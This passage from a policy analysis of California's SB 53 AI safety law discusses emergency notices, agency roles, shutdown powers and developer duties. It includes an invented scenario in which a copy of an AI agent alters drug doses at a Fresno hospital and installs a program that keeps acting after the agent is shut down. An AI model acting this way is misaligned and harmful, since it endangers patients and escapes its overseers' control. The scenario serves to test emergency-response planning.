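Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the act's main weakness in an emergency is that it doesn't require anyone to address the danger. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI points out that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk from a model already in use and have no duty under the act to reduce it. ARI wants any federal law to let government experts plan for such emergencies and give them the legal authority to respond.

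The best defense of SB 53 is that the Legislature designed it mainly to gather evidence. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. On their account, the act relies on companies to manage risks because they have much of the technical expertise, but gives government ways to check their claims. The state can then use what it learns to write stronger laws. They say SB 53 shouldn't be the last word, and that California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

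This reply works well for the ordinary report to Cal OES. A state that doesn't yet know how AI incidents happen could easily write a bad shutdown rule, and the dispute over Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to judge the danger from one demonstration. The reply works less well for the 24-hour notice, which makes sense only if somebody responds to it. The notice is a poor way to gather evidence because it can go to any appropriate agency, has no required contents and needn't appear in the state's statistics.

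The Legislature seems to have wanted a response as well, since the act's findings link timely reporting with responding to threats. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected the reporting system to ensure that severe events were "tracked and addressed in a timely manner".

Still, ARI was criticizing SB 53 as a model for federal law, and its criticism is too broad if applied to California. The state already has police, hospitals and an emergency system that can act on a warning without relying on SB 53. But it lacks a reliable way to make a developer stop a model, or even keep answering questions.

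### The hospital case, hour by hour

The hospital case shows how much the choice of agency could matter. In it, engineers in San Francisco discover at 10:00 on Friday 5 March 2027 that a second copy of their agent is changing doses at a hospital in Fresno. They shut it down within minutes, but it has already installed a small program on the hospital's pump server, and that program keeps changing doses.

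At 11:00 the company finds that program in the agent's logs and makes one call, to the Fresno police in one version and to Cal-CSIC in the other. The times are invented, and a better-organized company would also call the hospital.

| Time | The developer calls the Fresno police | The developer calls Cal-CSIC |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | A dispatcher asks what is happening and where | An analyst asks the same questions, then asks which accounts and addresses the agent used |
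| 11:10 | The dispatcher phones the hospital and sends an officer | The analyst looks for someone at the hospital who can act |
| 11:20 | A nursing supervisor tells staff to check every pump and disconnect it from the network | The switchboard transfers the analyst to the hospital's computer department |
| 11:45 | Nurses have set every dose by hand | The computer department disconnects the pump server, and nurses begin checking doses |
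| 12:10 | The officer takes a statement but can't examine the server | Nurses have set every dose by hand |
| 13:00 | The officer's report reaches a detective, who contacts the FBI | Cal-CSIC's team gets the hospital's permission to examine the server |
| 16:00 | The detective is still waiting for a technical specialist | The team removes the program, finds a stolen password and warns two other hospitals |
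| 18:00 | The hospital thinks the danger is over and reconnects the pumps, and the program starts again | The hospital reconnects the pumps safely |

In this example, the police protect the patients 25 minutes sooner because the dispatcher contacts the people in danger first. Cal-CSIC starts more slowly but prevents the second round of wrong doses. The developer could have had both advantages by calling both agencies, or by telling the dispatcher that nobody should reconnect the pumps until a specialist had checked the server.

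Either version could go much worse. The dispatcher might treat the call as an ordinary computer crime and pass it to a detective who is away until Monday. The Cal-CSIC analyst might spend an hour trying to confirm that the caller worked for the developer. The hospital's switchboard might not believe a warning from an unfamiliar state agency, since hospitals also get many fraudulent calls about their computers.

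The FBI would probably fall between the two. An operator would have to route the call to a field office, but an agent there could phone the hospital with some authority and trace the use of the stolen password across state lines. The bureau can also send a team of cyber specialists anywhere in the country within hours. For a single hospital, much of this help would arrive after the nurses had dealt with the immediate danger.

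The developer's delay could matter more than any of this. The company in the table calls an hour after discovering the danger, but SB 53 would let it wait until 10:00 on Saturday. If it did, the pumps would give wrong doses for another 23 hours before even the best-prepared agency knew of the problem.

### Improvements that need no new law

Cal OES could publish a direct Cal-CSIC number on its SB 53 portal page, beside the State Warning Center's. That number could be 1-833-REPORT-1, a toll-free line listed in Cal-CSIC's brochure *California Cyber Security Integration Center*, which is posted on a hospital association's website. Cal OES says it works to protect Californians online "24/7", but if nobody answers that line at night, the Warning Center's staff could pass calls to a Cal-CSIC duty officer.

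Agencies need the developers' phone numbers just as much. Each developer could give Cal OES a direct line to an engineer with permission to shut down a model, and Cal OES could test the line every few months without warning. Both sides could also agree on a way to confirm a caller's identity, since an analyst might otherwise lose time wondering whether the call was a hoax.

A phone script for the notice should include questions about what the agent changed and whether the equipment is safe to reconnect. Cal OES could send the same script to 911 centers, whose dispatchers already use scripts for calls about heart attacks and fires.

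Cal OES could also ask developers to copy it on every 24-hour notice. It can't require this under current law, but a large developer could promise to do so in its published safety framework, which the Attorney General can enforce. The developer could later remove the promise, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer could also use its framework to make an enforceable promise to notify an agency within one hour instead of 24.

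A sheriff, the county health officer, the local hospitals and Cal-CSIC could agree in advance that the local agency protects people while Cal-CSIC handles the technical work. Hospitals could also give Cal-CSIC conditional permission to examine their systems in an emergency. In the example above, that permission might have let the team start an hour sooner.

McClellan told the Assembly that some states go further by arranging incident-response help in advance, so that a county or water system can call the state and use it immediately. He works for a company that sells cybersecurity services, so legislators should compare the cost with other options. The idea is still sensible, particularly for small utilities that will never employ a specialist.

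Joint exercises would show whether any of these arrangements worked. Cal-CSIC already helps organizations plan discussion-based exercises, so it could run a small one for a developer, a 911 center and a hospital before attempting another Cyber Dawn. The most useful version would start with an unannounced call at two in the morning and measure how long it took a nurse to reach the pumps. Along with cyber staff, it should include the dispatchers and nurses who would make the first decisions to protect patients.

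One fair objection to spending much on this is that no California developer has publicly reported an incident that required a 24-hour notice, while criminals regularly attack hospitals and water systems. Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who co-chaired the August hearing, pointed out that some of the weaknesses witnesses described, such as systems with no passwords, have almost nothing to do with AI. Fixing those would probably prevent more harm in the next year than an AI exercise would. But most of the measures above are cheap, and a hospital that has practiced disconnecting its pumps will also be better prepared for a human attacker.

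### Improvements that need legislation

The most useful new duty might be for developers to keep helping after they give the notice. The Legislature could require a developer to keep a qualified engineer available until the receiving agency agreed that the danger had ended. This would address the problem in the police version of the hospital case, where nobody with technical knowledge spoke to the hospital before it reconnected the pumps. The duty would be much less contentious than a power to shut models down.

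A shutdown power would cover the rarer case in which a developer won't act. Newsom's administration has recommended one. A good version would require evidence of imminent serious harm, give the decision to a named official who was always available, and end any shutdown after a day or two unless a judge extended it. It should also let the official order something narrower, such as cutting off one agent or account, because hospitals may depend on the model.

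Legislators could give that job to Cal OES or revive the proposal for a Frontier Model Division, which an early version of SB 1047 would have placed inside the Department of Technology. A specialist office would understand the models better than a sheriff or a judge, but it would have to compete with AI companies, which pay very well, for a small group of experts. Cal OES already has an emergency operation and could borrow experts when needed, so it seems the better choice unless the state expects such incidents often. Either office would need authority to share incident reports with local agencies and other states.
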